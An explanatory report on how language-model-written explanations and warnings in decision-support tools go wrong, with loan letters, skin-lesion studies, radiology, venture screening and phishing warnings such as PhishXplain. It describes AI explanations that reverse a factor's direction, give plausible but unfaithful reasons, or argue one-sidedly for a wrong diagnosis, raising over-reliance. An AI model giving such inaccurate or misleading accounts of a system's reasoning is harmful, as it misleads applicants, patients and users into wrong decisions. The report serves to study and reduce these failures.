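# Fabricated and biased content in AI-written explanations and warnings for users of decision-support tools

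## What model-written explanations are and where errors enter

Decision-support tools are programs that give a person a prediction, recommendation or alert and leave the decision to that person. Banks use them to score loan applications, hospitals to assess skin lesions, and employers to flag suspicious email. Most users learn little from a score alone, so developers increasingly have a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, write an explanation, a few sentences that give the user reasons for the tool's output. The same models can write warnings, which alert a user to a danger and ask for a choice, such as whether to open a link.

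Model-written explanations are usually fluent, whether or not they are right. Suppose a bank's scoring model rates a woman's loan application as risky, and a loan officer turns it down. She receives a polite, clear explanation that gives three reasons: the 48-month loan she asked for is long, her account balance is low, and the "critical" entry in her credit history raised doubts about repayment. The loan length and the balance did count against her, but the scoring model had counted the credit history in her favour. If she believes the explanation, she may spend a year trying to repair something that was helping her application.

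The applicant is invented, but the odd detail about her credit history is based on a real example. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) includes an explanation written for an applicant in the German Credit dataset, a collection of loan applications from the 1970s. That applicant also wanted a 48-month loan, had a low balance, and had a history marked "critical/other credits", a label common among approved borrowers. In that instance, the language model correctly told the applicant that the history had helped.

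### Where the reasons come from

How far anyone can check such a text depends on the source of its reasons, and there are three common arrangements.

In the loan case, one model makes the prediction and a language model puts it into words. The prompt used by Van den Bulck and colleagues gives the language model a description of the data, the applicant's details next to those of accepted applicants, the predicted risk, the threshold for refusal, and the three most influential inputs with the size and direction of their influence. It also sets a limit of 250 words. A developer can compare the finished text with this material to check that the values, directions and order of importance are correct.

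Some of the text will describe things that aren't in the table. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) ask the language model to suggest why each input might have mattered, and they call these suggestions assumptions. In one example, a football team's many fouls lowered its chance of an award, supposedly because people dislike aggressive play. The table shows that the fouls counted against the team but has no data on what people dislike, so someone who knows football has to judge that part.

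A language model can also summarise the documents behind a recommendation, such as hospital notes, a credit file or a bank's lending rules. Anyone who has the documents can check the summary against them. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a summary stating that the American drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that it approved the vaccine in 2019. But a summary can match its documents and still fail as an explanation, because the documents may be wrong or may have had little to do with the recommendation. If a scoring model turned an applicant down mainly because of the length of her loan, an accurate summary of her credit file does not explain the refusal.

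An explanation is hardest to check when the language model makes the judgement and then explains it. An email filter built this way might flag a message and give as its reason that the link leads to an unfamiliar site. A user can check where the link goes, but no table or document shows whether the link caused the flag. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call this kind of text a self-explanation. They argue that the model generates it through the same process as the judgement, without access to information about how it reached that judgement. Asking for an explanation may even change the judgement. The remaining tests are indirect, such as removing the link to see whether the flag disappears. These tests can mislead, because even deleting a comma can change a language model's output.

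One product may combine several sources. A refusal letter could take its reasons from a scoring model, its advice from the bank's lending rules and its closing remarks from the language model alone, so different sentences in the letter would need different checks.

### SHAP values, worked through for one applicant

Where a separate model makes the prediction, the table of reasons often consists of SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. A SHAP value is a number that tells how far one input pushed one prediction up or down. The values obey an additive rule:

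prediction = baseline + sum of contributions

The baseline is the model's average prediction before it uses any information about the person. Suppose the bank's model uses only three inputs and predicts the probability that a borrower will default. Its baseline is 0.30, and the bank refuses applicants at 0.40 or above. The numbers here are invented.

| Input | Applicant's value | SHAP value | Direction |
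|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 48 months | +0.12 | towards refusal |
| Account balance | low | +0.08 | towards refusal |
| Credit history | "critical" | −0.05 | in her favour |

So her predicted risk is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.45, which is over the limit. The letter she received contains a sign error. It says an input counted against her when it counted in her favour. If that input had raised her risk by 0.05, the sum would be 0.55, which doesn't match the prediction. The applicant sees only the prose, so she cannot do this arithmetic.

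Each input's contribution, called its SHAP value, is an average. The procedure adds the applicant's details one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one moves the prediction. The size of the move can depend on which details came earlier. For example, loan length might add 0.10 if it comes before the account balance and 0.14 if it comes after, because a long loan looks riskier for someone with little money in the bank. Three inputs can be added in six orders, and loan length comes before balance in half of them, so its SHAP value is 0.12. Similarly, balance adds 0.06 before loan length and 0.10 after it, for an average of 0.08. Credit history subtracts 0.05 in every order.

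These numbers look more definitive in a table than they are. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it. One assumption is the choice of comparison group. A 48-month loan may be unusual among the bank's approved borrowers but ordinary among everyone who applied. Another is how to fill in the inputs that the model has not yet received. The software can draw them from the whole comparison group or only from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs revealed so far, and the two methods can give different SHAP values when the inputs are related to one another. A language model might therefore describe one table accurately and still contradict an equally defensible table for the same applicant.

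SHAP values are also a poor guide to what would happen if the applicant changed something. Subtracting the loan length's 0.12 from 0.45 gives 0.33, but the bank can't use that figure to promise her approval for a shorter loan. In this example, the loan length adds 0.14 once the other two inputs are in place, so the prediction without it would be 0.31. Neither figure is the score for an actual 18-month application, which the bank can get only by running the model again with 18 months entered. That score would still describe only the model's behaviour. Whether a shorter loan would make her more likely to repay is a causal question, and Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods measure association.

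### The basic terms, in altered sentences

This sentence reports the table correctly: "Your 48-month term counted most against you, your low account balance also counted against you, and your credit history helped slightly." Small changes to it produce each of the problems a reviewer has to look for.

| Term | Meaning | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication (also called hallucination) | Content that the source does not support, or that is false | "Your 48-month term and two missed payments last year counted against you." |
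| Omission | Something in the source that the user needed and the text left out | "Your low account balance counted against you, but your credit history helped slightly." |
| Faithfulness (here, a failure of it) | Agreement between an explanation and what it claims to describe | "Your 48-month term, low balance and credit history all counted against you." |
| Plausibility | How convincing an explanation sounds, faithful or not | "Your credit history counted against you, because people with past credit problems often struggle to repay." |
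| Bias | Unjustified differences in how the text treats social groups | "Your 48-month term counted most against you, and women often find long commitments hard to keep." |

The categories overlap. The reversed credit history is unfaithful and also a fabrication in the broad sense, because the source contradicts it. The omission in the table is serious because the missing reason is the biggest one and the one the applicant could most easily act on. It would be sensible to leave out an input that contributed only 0.001.

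Bias is rarely as obvious as it is in the last row. Usually each letter looks acceptable, and the difference appears only when someone compares many of them. Van den Bulck and colleagues compare groups for differences in accuracy, tone and how much of a person's situation the text covers. The groups are defined by protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex, race, age or health on which the law restricts unequal treatment. For example, a man with an identical file might read that a shorter term would improve his chances, while the woman reads only that her term was too long. A language model can also produce unequal results without referring to sex. If it reverses the credit history of everyone marked "critical", and that label is more common among women, women will receive false explanations more often than men.

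### True, faithful and plausible

People often confuse these three properties, partly because researchers use the technical terms inconsistently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers use "faithfulness" for agreement with the text a model received, and others for agreement with the reasoning that produced its output. Both meanings apply to the loan letter. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compare the prose with the SHAP table, but this comparison provides information about the scoring model only if the table is faithful to that model.

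An explanation can be factually true and still misstate why a system made a recommendation. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) gives an example in which a system suggests *The Bourne Identity* because people who liked James Bond films also liked it. The explanation given is that the film is an action movie about a spy, which is true, but the system never used that fact. The paper also gives an example of a factual error, in which the explanation recommends *The Bourne Identity* to a fan of *Casino Royale* because it is "also in Paris".

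An explanation can also be faithful to the model but false about the applicant. Suppose the bank has attached someone else's account balance to her file. An explanation that attributes the decision to her low balance is faithful, because the scoring model did rely on that figure, but false, because her balance is not low. The explanation is useful because it gives her something specific to dispute. Herrewijnen and colleagues note more generally that a model can produce a wrong prediction along with a faithful account of the reasoning behind it.

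According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a plausible explanation seems logical to its audience whether or not it is correct or faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that the judge takes to be the model's own. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since a garbled one would at least put the judge on guard.

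### Why an expected reason can displace the true one

Sign errors like the one in the loan letter tend to follow patterns in the text a language model was trained on. The model learns from an enormous quantity of text which words are likely to follow which, and in that text bad credit histories often lead to refusals. When it reaches the credit history in a letter about a refusal, "counted against you" is therefore a likelier continuation than "helped you". Only a minus sign in the applicant's table indicates otherwise, and the model sometimes writes the likelier phrase anyway. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the result a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values.

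Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues connect this to a known weakness of language models: associations from training can override conflicting information in the prompt. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, give much the same explanation for credit, where the learned associations include the ideas that high income is good and young borrowers are risky. Both teams infer this from finished texts, not from the language models' inner workings, so it remains a hypothesis, though a plausible one. It also fits how scoring models behave. In Pratama and Tseng's account, a borrower's income can raise the predicted risk when the loan is large and lower it otherwise, so a rule of thumb about income will be wrong for some borrowers.

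Van den Bulck and colleagues describe another way the same kind of error can arise, when the listed reasons do not seem to support the decision. If the bank refused everyone at 0.20 or above, an applicant with contributions of −0.03, −0.02 and −0.02 would end up at 0.23 and be turned down, even though every input counted in her favour. The accurate explanation is awkward because the bank's limit is below its baseline, and her favourable inputs did not lower her result enough to meet it. A language model prompted to explain why she was unsuccessful may give a tidier reason instead, by presenting a favourable input as a problem or inventing a problem.

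Developers can make a language model always choose the most probable next word, which largely eliminates random variation between runs. But Pratama and Tseng point out that if the most probable word is wrong, the system will produce the same wrong explanation each time.

### Misleading text with nothing false in it

Suppose the bank corrects the letter to read, "Your credit history helped, but your 48-month term and low account balance put your application above our risk limit." Every part of this is true, and it mentions all three inputs, but the applicant will probably still conclude that the case against her was clear. The scoring model estimated her risk of default at 45%, which means she was more likely to repay than not, and her risk was only just above the limit. If the balance came from a single reading on the day before payday, the evidence against her was even weaker.

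An explanation of a skin lesion alert can mislead even if every statement in it is true. "The lesion has an irregular border, which is a warning sign for melanoma" may be accurate, but harmless moles can have irregular borders too, and the tool's score may have barely reached the alert threshold. A patient would learn neither of these things from the explanation. To address cases like this, Maes and colleagues propose a standard of "broad truthfulness", which rules out both false statements and framing that leaves the user with a wrong picture of the system. An explanation may still omit details that make no difference to that picture.

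It can be hard to tell which details those are, because the table of reasons may itself obscure something important. In the lending data that Pratama and Tseng use, each loan has an internal grade, which they take to reflect the borrower's past defaults. Their scoring model relies heavily on the grade, so the SHAP values attribute a great deal of influence to it and almost none to the defaults. A letter based on those values would leave out the defaults. They observe that the letter would be accurate about the model but could still mislead the applicant about the decision. Checking each sentence of the letter against the table would reveal no error.

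## How wrong explanations change users' decisions

A wrong explanation does most of its harm when someone acts on it. To measure that harm, researchers compare the decisions people make using the same tool with and without explanations. They have to analyze cases where the tool was right separately from cases where it was wrong. If an explanation simply makes people follow the tool more often, it will improve their decisions in the first group and worsen them in the second, and a single average will obscure both effects. Researchers call following a tool's output when it is wrong over-reliance.

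### Lay people judging moles

The most detailed evidence comes from dermatology. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs of skin showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Participants first read a short guide to the usual signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Each person then judged 12 photographs twice, once with help from an AI classifier and once without. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on ten of each person's 12 photographs, close to its real accuracy.

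All four groups saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence. The first group saw nothing else. The second also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, the third saw similar photographs with the same label, and the fourth read a short text by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. The researchers used a version from early 2024, several generations behind current models.

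GPT-4V received the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and was instructed to explain the reason for that diagnosis to a lay person. It had no information about how the classifier had reached the diagnosis, so it could argue for the diagnosis but could not report the classifier's reasons.

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows how accuracy changed in each group, in percentage points.

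| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

In the table, the more an explanation helped users when the classifier was right, the more it hurt them when the classifier was wrong. This is what one would expect if the explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the classifier.

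The individual differences are less certain than they look in the table. Compared with the bare prediction, text raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong, but either difference alone could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and p = 0.11). The combined effect is statistically significant. The gap between people's accuracy when the classifier was right and when it was wrong was about 11 points wider with text (95% confidence interval 1 to 22 points). Text therefore probably tied people's accuracy more closely to the classifier's, but it is uncertain how much of that effect was extra help and how much was extra harm.

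These figures come from the preprint, and they match accounts of the version *Nature Medicine* published on August 4, 2026. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) gives the same 13.4, 21.1 and 14.6 points. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, quotes him as reporting a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%.

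Nearly all of the overall improvement came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles. Across the four groups, accuracy on moles rose by 11 points with the AI, while accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### The break-even point

These results allow a rough calculation of when adding text to a prediction pays off. If the tool is right in a share *p* of cases, then

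average effect of text = 4.8 × *p* − 6.5 × (1 − *p*)

This equals zero when *p* is 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%. Below that, text lowers average accuracy compared with the bare prediction. At the 83% accuracy that participants experienced, text adds 4.0 points when the classifier is right and loses 1.1 when it is wrong, for a net gain of 2.9. That matches the difference between 7.7 and 4.8 in the last column of the table.

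In 1,000 judgements, the classifier would be right about 833 times, and the text explanations would produce about 40 more correct answers in those cases. In the other 167, they would produce about 11 more mistakes. A developer who measured only average accuracy would see a net gain of about 29 correct answers, miss the 11 added mistakes, and conclude that the explanations work.

Whether 40 better answers are worth 11 worse ones depends on how much harm the mistakes do. At this level of accuracy, text does more harm than good if the average extra mistake causes more than about 3.7 times as much harm as the average extra correct answer prevents. That could easily happen in dermatology, where mistaking a melanoma for a mole may delay cancer treatment, while the opposite mistake usually leads to an afternoon lost to a medical appointment.

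The true break-even point could be well above or below 58%, because that figure is calculated from the two differences that are not significant separately. The figure also assumes that people would react to a less accurate tool in the same way, although they might well notice its mistakes and trust it less.

Using it as a safety threshold has a further problem, because by the time average accuracy revealed that the text was harmful, users would already be better off without the tool. By the same arithmetic, the bare prediction does worse than no AI once the classifier is right less than about 63% of the time, and the prediction with text does worse than no AI below about 61%. The average effect stayed positive in this experiment because the classifier was accurate. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers,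 as saying that the model's errors hurt people more than its correct answers helped them, but that the model was rarely wrong.

### Misleading people without inventing anything

An explanation can mislead users even when it doesn't fabricate anything. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely contained invented or wrong clinical signs. More often, they cited signs that were only partly present or hard to make out. In one case the classifier labelled an atypical but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Atypical moles are often lopsided, so a participant who compared the text with the photograph would have found the statement reasonable and might have taken it as confirmation of the diagnosis.

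The prompt probably contributed. It limited GPT-4V to criteria it was certain of, which may explain why the model invented so little. But it also required the model to give reasons for a diagnosis that was already fixed, and to say nothing else. A model following those instructions could not write that the border looks irregular but the diagnosis is doubtful. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have produced an unduly confident tone. A developer's check for fabrications would have passed most of these texts, including the ones that misled people.

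Lay participants also seem to have paid limited attention to the quality of the explanations they read. Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, people gained roughly 11 points more from text than from heat maps, and 9 points more than from sets of similar photographs. When the classifier was wrong, text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

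Xu and colleagues suggest that viewers have to interpret a heat map partly for themselves, while a text gives them a finished argument. A phrase such as "irregular border" may even change how someone sees an ambiguous edge. This explanation would account for the pattern, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

Users may not notice outright fabrications in an explanation, even though these might be easier to spot than a one-sided selection of true details. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated search-and-rescue task, in which software agents move through a grid of rooms, clear rubble and help victims. Twenty-nine participants, mostly university students, read explanations of an agent's moves and marked anything that seemed false or illogical. Their marks had no significant relationship to where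 the fabrications were.

The paper concludes that people cannot reliably detect fabrications, but this result is too uncertain to support that. The odds of participants marking an explanation were 1.6 times as high when it contained a fabrication, but the 95% interval implied by the reported error runs from about 0.3 to 10. Participants may have been very poor at detecting fabrications or fairly good at it, and a larger study would be needed to tell which.

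In interviews, some participants said they knew that an explanation did not match what the agent was doing, but still liked it as much as the accurate one, or more. They reasoned that it could have been true of an agent with a different strategy. This suggests that asking users whether an explanation is helpful is a poor way to find errors.

The same study shows how such mismatches can arise. When GPT-4 had only examples of the agent's past moves, it tended to explain the agent's behavior as if rescue came first, as one would expect in a rescue task. Zhang and colleagues checked 20 explanations of ambiguous moves by agents that were exploring every room before helping anyone, and none identified that strategy. When the researchers gave GPT-4 rules that approximated the agent's decisions, 90% did. The credit-history error in the loan letter was similar, because the letter gave the expected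 reason instead of the true one.

### How far expertise protects

Text explanations had a different effect on the 153 primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' second experiment, who had a harder task. They saw photographs that could show any of 34 skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses for each. The AI helping them was right on about 9.5 of 12 images on average. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing it with a text explanation raised it by 17.7, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

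Lead author Orson Xu, quoted by Zewe, says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the result is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because physicians who were right 11.5% of the time had very little accuracy to lose. A physician could also abandon one wrong diagnosis for the AI's different wrong diagnosis without changing the accuracy figures.

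A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more helpful. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they were correct on some images where the AI was right but on none where it was wrong. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the lay participants. Greater knowledge of skin disease went with less deference. The measure is crude, however, because someone who ignored the AI and got the hard images wrong would also count as deferential. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that deferential lay participants were less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%). They may have followed the AI because they were unsure, or the label may partly reflect poor skill at the task.

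Text explanations did give the physicians one benefit, a better idea of when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without any AI.

Radiologists gained more from explanations, but the benefit depended on the format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, for 2,020 assessments in all. Some radiologists had no AI help, and the rest saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

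Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI. The short answer raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. The list led radiologists into error most often. When its top diagnosis was wrong, they followed it in 63% to 80% of assessments, depending on whether the explanation was accurate. With the other two formats, they followed wrong advice in roughly 25% to 31% of assessments. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth.

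The accuracy of the explanation made less difference than the accuracy of the diagnosis. When GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was correct, radiologists followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94% of the time if it contained errors. It seems that even specialists may not object to faulty reasoning when they agree with the conclusion. That is harmless for the case at hand, but it means that developers can learn little from their agreement about whether the explanation was correct.

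The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may not come from the text alone, because the groups also received advice of different quality. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a short answer and 65% with its first choice on the list. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference statistically, but lost it when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this restriction also removes many of the cases in which AI support could make a difference. The figures on wrong advice have a similar weakness, since they come from four to seven cases per format, and the cases were not all the same.

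Users may also defer more to an AI when they see its answer before giving their own. In the dermatology experiments, half the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and half saw the AI's answer first. Seeing it first increased the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 points among lay people, which was not statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group that read text. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weakness in the protection that expertise gives.

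This finding is tentative because the 153 physicians were spread over eight groups, so 19 points amounts to about four people. Final accuracy was also about the same in either order, for both physicians and lay people. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, which seems a sensible precaution when a user has a view to commit to. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians most when they arrived before the physicians had formed a hypothesis.

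### Judgements with no clear right answer

Many decision-support tools deal with questions that no test can settle, such as which job applicants or funding proposals deserve a closer look. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on this kind of decision at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ventures with a social purpose. In the first round of a real global health competition, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals, making 3,002 pass-or-reject decisions. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

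Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when the AI recommended rejection. Both AI groups made better decisions than people working alone. Adding written rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions any more than the bare recommendation did. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the rationales led people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. In the trade press, iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that explanations may lead to worse decisions than bare recommendations, which is a broader claim than the 2025 paper's summary supports.

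*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier account of the experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, separates objective criteria, which an evaluator can check against the application, from subjective ones, which call for an opinion. People followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on the subjective criteria when it came with a rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference on the objective criteria.

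Experts and non-experts reacted alike, which seems to contradict the dermatology results. But the researchers counted MIT Solve employees, sponsors and reviewers as experts, a much looser standard than medical training. Expertise may also help less when there is no fact to know. A physician can recognise that a rash does not look like Lyme disease, but an experienced reviewer who disagrees that a proposal "lacks originality" has no way to show that the statement is wrong.

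Mouse-tracking data give some support to the idea that checking matters. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more, and so presumably looked more closely, were more likely to overrule it, especially when they had a rationale to read. A specific reason gives a sceptical reader something to look up. However, the data cannot show whether checking led evaluators to doubt the AI, since those who already doubted it may have clicked more for that reason.

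### An experiment in which accuracy did not change

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) preregistered the prediction that persuasive explanations would make people less accurate. Of the 320 people they recruited online, half judged whether students would pass a course, and half judged whether people in census records earned more than a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

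Accuracy was about the same in all the groups. People followed the AI somewhat more often when they had explanations. The increase was clearest for neutral explanations and levelled off for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because the exaggerated language put readers off. A follow-up analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Participants who saw only the prediction were better at telling good predictions from bad ones.

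This result on accuracy is compatible with the large swings among lay people judging moles. GPT-4o was right only about 67% to 76% of the time on these tasks. At that accuracy, the break-even formula from the dermatology experiment predicts that text will raise average accuracy by one to two points, because the extra help and the extra harm nearly cancel out. With 80 people in each condition, the GPT-4o experiment could easily have missed a change that small, so it does not show that explanations are harmless. The reliance figures, which show people following bad advice more often, are more relevant for a developer.

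The effect on reliance was still modest, probably in part because of the study's design. Participants had the same facts as the AI. If the explanation cited a student's study time, they could look it up in the table and decide how much it mattered. They also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so over 20 decisions they could find out that the AI was often wrong. Lay people in the dermatology experiment had the photograph, but they could not learn from a short guide how to judge whether a border is irregular enough to worry about. Their AI was also wrong on only two of 12 images, so they had less reason to become suspicious.

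The ability to check an explanation accounts for much of the variation across these studies. The MIT Solve evaluators resisted rationales about objective criteria but deferred to those about subjective ones. Physicians could compare the text with their training. On this view, expertise protects people to the extent that it helps them check the explanation. This is an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways, including the model, the subject and the stakes. The MIT Solve comparison comes closest to a direct test because it involved the same evaluators and the same AI, but the subjective and objective criteria differed in more than how easily people could check them.

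Newer language models may not reduce the problem. They make fewer mistakes in many tasks, so there are fewer cases in which they can mislead users. But the texts that misled lay people in the dermatology experiment were already mostly free of invented signs, and a more fluent argument for a wrong label could be more convincing. Marusich and colleagues ran their prompts on more recent models and, from reading the resulting texts, saw no reason to expect a substantially different outcome, though they did not test those texts on people.

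How risky an explanation is therefore depends on who reads it. A loan officer who receives a letter about a refused application can open the file, compare the stated reasons with the SHAP values and recall how similar borrowers turned out. The applicant has only the letter and no training in credit risk, so among the participants in these experiments she most resembles the lay person looking at a mole. A disclaimer or a paragraph with the arguments against the decision might help her, but a bank would have to test that on people in her position rather than on its own staff.

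## Warnings: fixed wording, filled-in templates or free text

The developer of a warning system can use one fixed message for every case, write sentences with blanks for a language model to fill in, or let the model write the whole text. Most of the research concerns phishing, in which a criminal poses as a bank, a shop or a colleague to obtain passwords or money. Researchers have tried all three approaches in phishing warnings but have rarely compared them.

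Suppose an email claims to come from Amazon but links to amazonservices.com.cz, an address the company doesn't use.

| Form | Possible warning | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message | "This link may lead to a deceptive site." | The alarm may be false, and the user gets no reason to check |
| Template | "The link leads to [amazonservices.com.cz], which is not an address that [Amazon] uses." | The model may choose the wrong sentence or fill in a blank wrongly |
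| Free text | "This address has '.com' in the middle to make you think of Amazon. Thieves could take over your account if you sign in." | Any part may be wrong, including the advice |

### Fixed messages and habituation

When Chrome, Firefox or Safari blocks a phishing site, the user sees a standard message from Google Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous sites. The wording is the same for a fake bank and a fake parcel service. A fixed message can't contain an invented reason, and the company's security staff and lawyers need to approve it only once. It can still be false, because the detector sometimes flags a harmless site.

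A fixed message gives the user nothing to check, and the browser often has no explanation to show. People who report a site to most blocklists are asked for little more than its address (Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh, 2025, *Explain, Don't Just Warn!*). Adding an explanation seems to help. In an experiment by Greco and colleagues, the click-through rate on phishing links was 20.8% with generic warnings and 11.8% with explanations written by people (p = 0.032; cited in Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025, *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*).

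People also stop noticing a message they have seen many times (habituation). Desolda, Greco and Viganò (2024), in *APOLLO*, expect model-written reasons to hold attention better than fixed wording because the text changes with each email. They cite a brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues in which warnings that changed their appearance held attention better than static ones. Their expectation is plausible, but their study and the other phishing experiments described here showed each participant at most four warnings in a single session, too few to test it.

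Cau and colleagues report that greater familiarity was associated with riskier behavior. In the groups where the association was strongest, each extra point on a five-point familiarity scale was associated with roughly double the odds of clicking through (odds ratio 2.20). However, participants rated their familiarity after making their decisions, and the association was significant only for some of the warnings. This is weak evidence for habituation, which builds up over weeks or months.

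Hospitals have more experience with ignored warnings. *MARD* (2026), a paper on predicting drug interactions, cites a review of 16 studies in which prescribers overrode 90% of interaction alerts. It attributes this more to the content of the alerts than to their number, since a note about a "possible interaction" leaves out the mechanism and the supporting evidence. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* puts more weight on the number of alerts. It cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than nurses who received fewer than ten.

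If the problem is the content of the alerts, a language model that writes specific reasons could solve it, but if there are too many alerts, better wording would at most delay the moment when people stop reading them. The override rate doesn't show which of these is the problem, because doctors may have been right to dismiss most of those alerts.

### Templates: how PhishXplain fills in the blanks

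Saha Roy and colleagues built PhishXplain, a browser extension that replaces the standard message with specific reasons. To prepare it, two researchers examined 1,000 sites from PhishTank, a public database of reported phishing pages, and noted every suspicious feature a visitor could see. They identified 26 features, such as spelling errors, false urgency and requests for sensitive information, and wrote a fill-in-the-blank sentence for each. The sentence for spelling errors begins, "The website has typos such as", followed by two blanks. Because 998 of the sites had four features or fewer, the researchers limited each warning to four.

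The system starts only after the browser's own detector has flagged a site, and then works as follows:

1. The extension collects the site's address and the code of the page as the user would see it.
2. A program puts numbered markers around the parts of the page that phishing sites often misuse, such as links, buttons and forms.
3. The first prompt asks a language model to pick out the suspicious parts and match each one to a feature on the list.
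4. The second prompt, which runs once for each feature, gives the model the relevant piece of code and asks it to fill in the blanks.
5. The program draws a coloured box around each suspicious part on a screenshot and shows the screenshot next to the finished sentences.

The language model is Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta that runs on an ordinary computer, so the user's browsing data stays private. It produces a warning in about five seconds.

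A filled-in template can be wrong because the model chose the wrong template or because it filled in the blanks incorrectly. If the model selects "spelling errors" for a page without any, the whole sentence is false, including the part that people wrote. In a test on 100 phishing sites, 13% of the features that Llama 3.2 3B selected were not on the page, and 7% of the correctly selected features came with wrong details. About 81% of its statements therefore had both a correct feature and correct details.

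The share of selected features that were absent from the page depended on the model. It was 64% with Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller version, and 10% with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The 10% is not clearly better than 13% on 100 sites, and the larger model took a minute per warning.

Saha Roy and colleagues combine several measures into a reliability score out of ten, which can make a bad warning look acceptable. In their worked example, a warning lists four features, but one is a countdown timer that doesn't exist and another has an invented detail. The warning still scores 7.3, partly because it left nothing out. A developer would learn more from a count of false statements.

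The researchers then ran PhishXplain for a month on live sites from PhishTank. Google Safe Browsing flagged 7,091 of them, and PhishXplain produced warnings for 6,659 (94%). The rest had no suspicious features that the system could show to a visitor. The researchers checked each stated reason by hand for a random sample of 500 sites and judged 1,316 of 1,368 reasons (96%) correct. They don't explain why this result is much better than the one for the first 100 sites, but they may have applied a looser standard, since they counted a reason as correct if it fitted the site's phishing characteristics.

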